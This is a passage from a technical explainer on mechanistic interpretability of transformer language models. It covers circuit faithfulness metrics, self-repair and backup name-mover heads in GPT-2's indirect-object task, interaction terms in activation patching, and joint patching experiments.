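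A circuit from a sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. One could test it by blocking the corresponding edges in the original, or by blocking all the others. The difference between 9 and 61 heads suggests that the nine would not be enough.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common definition:

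$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

The three terms are the average result (such as the logit difference) for the circuit, the full model, and the model with everything disabled. If these are 3.2, 3.5 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 2.7/3 = 0.9. The paper also measures *completeness* by disabling only the circuit. If the circuit is complete, nothing left in the model can do the task, so the same formula should give 0.

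Haklay and colleagues instead divide the circuit's result by the model's without subtracting a baseline, and separately count how often the two predict the same token. "Disabled" can mean setting outputs to zero, replacing them with their averages over many prompts (*mean ablation*), or replacing them with outputs from a corrupted prompt (*resample ablation*). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that two popular libraries also count edges differently.

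Averages can also hide large disagreements on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested four circuits for the indirect-object task, one found by hand and the others by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. With mean ablation, the circuits preserved 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. When a model is usually right, errors hardly affect the average, so a circuit can score well while leaving out whatever causes them. Other circuits reproduced more of the errors: 51.4% for a larger EAP-IG circuit with resample ablation, and 69.4% for one on the Python documentation task.

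*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods 30 times per task with different samples of prompts. When two circuits had the same size and came from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes matched the model's behaviour less well in a broader evaluation. How often this happened depended on how the evaluation disabled the components outside the circuit. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore not enough reason to choose one circuit over another.

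### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues tested whether a search finds different circuits when the words change but the task doesn't. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, after which the model had to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate samples in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

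In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, however, most of the variation in which edges the circuits contained came from repeating the search with new samples. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 39% of their combined edges, compared with 37% for circuits from different bands.

The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. When Makou and colleagues tested circuits on another sample from the same band, their accuracy averaged 99.0 to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own sample, depending on the model. They then added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition to the edges shared by all five, which helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as the condition the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three conditions recovered at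 least 99% of the accuracy that the edges shared by all five lacked.

In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size rather than specialisation, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and include most of the edges in the circuits for common words. On a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the gap did not recur.

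The way researchers evaluate circuits can hide how incomplete the circuits are. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search discarded. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest than when they kept only the selected edges. A claim about particular edges therefore needs a test that disables all the others.

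To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits for the two cues differed in edges and function. For the Pythia models, however, they gave each edge a single score for all positions, so they can't rule out that the models use the same edges at different positions for rare and common words.

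## When connections replace or depend on one another

Most circuit searches score edges one at a time, but removing an important edge may have little effect on the prediction if another edge takes over. For example, using the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues studied the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the position of the final "to". They replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

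### Backup name movers

With the name movers still disabled, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output. Heads that had previously contributed little now raised the logit of "Mary". They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them *backup name movers*. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John".

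*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one of them, L10H6, in more detail. In the intact model, this head already gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29 but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the main name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

Two heads that normally suppress "Mary", the *negative name movers* L10H7 and L11H10, also help make up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues replaced what these two heads receive from the name movers with vectors from sentences with unrelated names. The heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with attention weights differing by only 0.08 and 0.0006, so their attention no longer favored the right answer.

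An invented example shows how the two responses combine. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, the negative name movers subtract 1.5, and all other components add 2, for a total of 3.5. If we remove the name movers, the negative name movers stop subtracting, and the backups raise the other components' contribution from 2 to 3.3. The total is now 3.3, a drop of only 0.2, although the name movers had been adding 3.

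### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much that logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers would also lose an input they need.

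In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance.

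These experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured it for every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, and then tested other model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, later components added back more than the head had contributed, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

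### Proposed causes

Dropout may contribute to self-repair in GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues suspected. This technique randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors robust networks. But dropout can't be the general cause, because the Chinchilla model also shows self-repair and its developers trained it without dropout.

Part of the repair comes from the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds, the change is

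$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a logit is 15, a head directly adds 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rescaling affects a logit difference less because the difference is smaller. With a difference of 3.5, the same rescaling adds back only 0.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

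The MLPs' response to removing a head came from small sets of neurons. Some neurons partly cancel what a head adds to a logit, so removing the head also removes the cancellation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For example, for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

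A more speculative explanation is that the residual stream is a draft of the final answer, which each layer updates to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves less error for the others to correct. Rushing and Nanda found support for this when they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation probably doesn't cover every kind of head.

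Some of the opposition exists before any component is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, and a layer's correction grew with the previous layer's output. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair in its indirect-object circuit also reflects opposition between heads that is already present in the clean run.

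*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured both kinds of response while removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. With each removal, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying contributed less, until they suppressed almost nothing. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so they must respond to a change that reaches them by another route. Testing only the direct connection would miss this response.

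### The interaction term in a patching experiment

Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the *interaction* term by which noising and denoising differ. As before, $Y(p,q)$ is the output on prompt $p$ with one component's vector from prompt $q$, where each prompt is clean ($c$) or corrupted ($r$). Denoising measures what they call the *pure effect*, $Y(r,c) - Y(r,r)$. Noising measures the pure effect plus

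$$\text{interaction} = Y(c,c) - Y(r,c) - Y(c,r) + Y(r,r)$$

Calculating the interaction requires all four runs. For edge A in an AND gate, where the answer requires both A and B, the outputs in the order of the formula are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the interaction is 1. For an OR gate, where either edge is enough, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction is −1. A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model also has its clean input, and a negative one means that it has a smaller effect then, often because another part of the model already does the same job.

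A second kind of interaction compares two components with each other. It is the loss from noising both together minus the sum of the losses from noising each alone. The signs are now reversed, since two redundant edges do more damage together than their separate losses suggest:

| Gate | Pure effect of A | Interaction of A with the rest | Loss from noising A | Loss from noising A and B | Pair interaction |
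|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction also depends on the prompts. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, the interaction equals $\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small if the prompts are similar. This explains why Vig and colleagues found nearly independent heads in their study of gender bias, where the two prompts differed only in "he" and "she".

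### What each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. These are the results for some heads in the indirect-object circuit, with ranks among all 144 heads:

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
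| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but noising it lowers the model's performance by only 0.294. Noising L9H6, a name mover, even improves performance, so a search that relied on noising would classify this head as harmful. The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

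Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect the repeated name, in the top 26. Ranking by pure effect includes only one of them, L5H5. These heads help by getting later heads to attend to "Mary". The corrupted prompt usually doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring one of these heads in that prompt leaves the name movers with nothing useful to copy.

With these prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompt merely swapped the two names. But using similar prompts doesn't solve the problem, because with swapped names, ranking by noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

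Pair interactions show which heads replace one another. Noising the backup head L10H2 reduces performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers are removed. L11H2, another backup, hurts the right answer in the intact model but helps it after the removal. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the heads that most resemble name movers, have about the same effect with or without the name movers, so a head that does the same kind of work as another isn't necessarily its backup.

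The sign of a pair interaction isn't enough to identify the mechanism either. S-inhibition heads and negative name movers have positive pair interactions, as redundant heads do, but they don't replace each other. Removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 reduces the harm that the negative name mover L10H7 does to the right answer from 1.25 to 0.62.

### Removing more heads can do less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then noised whole groups of heads. GPT-2 small normally favours "Mary" over "John" by a logit difference of about 3.6. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered this difference by 4.75, so the model favoured "John" by more than 1. Noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which left the model with almost no preference.

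The other 118 heads account for this difference. Noising them in the intact model lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. Noising them when the circuit is already disabled raises it by 1.08, so without the circuit they push the model towards "John". The pair interaction between the two groups is −2.52, and apart from rounding the total follows:

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67$$

A circuit test that disables only the heads inside the circuit therefore measures both the loss of those heads and how the remaining heads respond to the abnormal input they receive.

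### What single-site patching can distinguish

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines which interactions a researcher could detect by patching one component at a time. If an earlier component A feeds a later component B, we can summarise their outputs by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. When we patch A, B recomputes its output, and in the simplest case the pairs $(a, b)$ lie on a line $b = ma + c$. When we patch B, A keeps its clean value $a_0$, so the pairs lie on the vertical line $a = a_0$.

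Patching one component at a time reaches only these two lines. It can't distinguish two mechanisms that agree on both lines and differ elsewhere. Suppose the clean values are both 0 and B responds to A with $b = 2a$. The output might be $a + b$, or it might be $a + b + a(b - 2a)$:

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | Output of the first mechanism | Output of the second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
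| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In this table, only *joint patching*, which sets both outputs at once, separates them. In general, the hidden term is a multiple of $(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$, which is zero on both lines. The problem grows with the number of components. If all the connections are linear and the possible mechanisms are polynomials of degree 3 or less, single-site patching can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five.

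Kadu and colleagues examined real connections in 185 runs, using pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on tasks such as indirect object identification and naming capitals. B's outputs scattered around the line, so single-site patching could in principle detect every polynomial of degree 3 or less. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the predicted interaction term was more than ten times larger on the states that joint patching reached, which made joint patching far more informative about that interaction. In 180 runs, joint patching's advantage was larger for the predicted term than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

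These figures describe how visible an interaction would be if the model had one, but they don't show that it does. Kadu and colleagues planned the analysis after seeing the data, and the 185 runs aren't independent evidence because many of them share prompts.

Comparisons between single-site and joint patching also need equal ranges. At first, the single-site patches went beyond the values from the other prompt and the joint patches didn't, and joint patching appeared to be worse at detecting at least one term in 105 of the 185 runs. With matched ranges, this happened in nine runs.

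### Does a head's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues tested for an actual interaction in the indirect-object circuit. Suppose patching a name mover changes the logit difference by 0.5. They asked whether it would still change it by 0.5 after a change to an S-inhibition head. Let $L(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head outputs $u$ and the name mover outputs $v$, with $u_0$ and $v_0$ for the clean outputs. The test combines four runs:

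$$T = \big[L(u,v) - L(u,v_0)\big] - \big[L(u_0,v) - L(u_0,v_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the name mover's effect after the S-inhibition head has changed, and the second is its effect in ordinary patching. If $T$ is zero, the two effects are equal. Ordinary patching generally produces neither of the runs in the first bracket, because the name mover recomputes its output when the S-inhibition head changes.

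One experiment paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 combinations passed its checks. Each combination had 256 joint settings of the two outputs. In the median combination, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, calculated as a root mean square over these settings. The largest deviation at any single setting had a median of 17.4% across combinations.

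A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates met both criteria for a small change in every template. The comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to rounding error. The result therefore remains exploratory under the preregistered rules.

A model fitted to single-site results can't easily replace the two extra runs. Kadu and colleagues tried cubic polynomials, whose predictions of $T$ had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

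### Why the two results are compatible

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of −2.281 for the name mover L9H9, while Kadu and colleagues found almost none between name movers and S-inhibition heads. The experiments measured different things. Kadu and colleagues set the name mover's output by hand, so the S-inhibition head couldn't change it, and tested only whether the effects of two fixed outputs add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads respond, and they compared a component with the rest of the model, which they switched from one prompt to the other.

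The earlier example of a head that steers a name mover shows how both results can be true. The name mover adds 2.8 to the logit difference with the early head's vector and 0 without it. If we let the name mover's output change with its input, removing either head or both lowers the logit difference by 2.8. The pair interaction is 2.8 − 5.6 = −2.8, as in an AND gate. If we instead hold the name mover's output at its clean value, removing the early head doesn't change the logit difference. Removing the name mover's output lowers it by 2.8 with or without the early head, so $T$ is zero.

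S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, and Kadu and colleagues block this route. Their result lets a researcher add the effects of the two heads' outputs once both are known, but not predict the name mover's output after an S-inhibition head has changed.

### Joint tests before calling an edge unimportant

Suppose a researcher blocks the edge from "Mary" to "to" in L10H2 and the logit difference barely moves. Before concluding that the edge is unimportant, four further experiments are worth running:

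1. Put the edge's clean vector into a corrupted run. If this restores much of the answer, other edges probably replace it in the clean run.
2. Block the edges from "Mary" to "to" in the three main name movers, then block the L10H2 edge as well. A larger loss than before identifies it as a backup.
3. Block the edge while holding the negative name movers and the final normalization factor at their clean values. A loss that appears only now was hidden by weaker suppression or by rescaling.
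4. If the first experiment has no effect, restore the edge together with the edges it may depend on, such as those from the second "John" to "to". This can reveal an AND gate that denoising one edge would miss.

The second experiment revealed the backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns that experiment into a search by removing the known heads first and then scoring the rest. For the third experiment, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing layer normalization or patching specific paths. They advise against setting outputs to zero, which changes the length of the residual stream vector the most.

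Researchers can't test every combination, because the 15,120 attention edges for the sentence about Mary and John form about 114 million pairs, before counting larger groups. They have to choose groups by their suspected role, and this can fail too. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads left the two with similar logit differences. But a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap found sets that left them up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.
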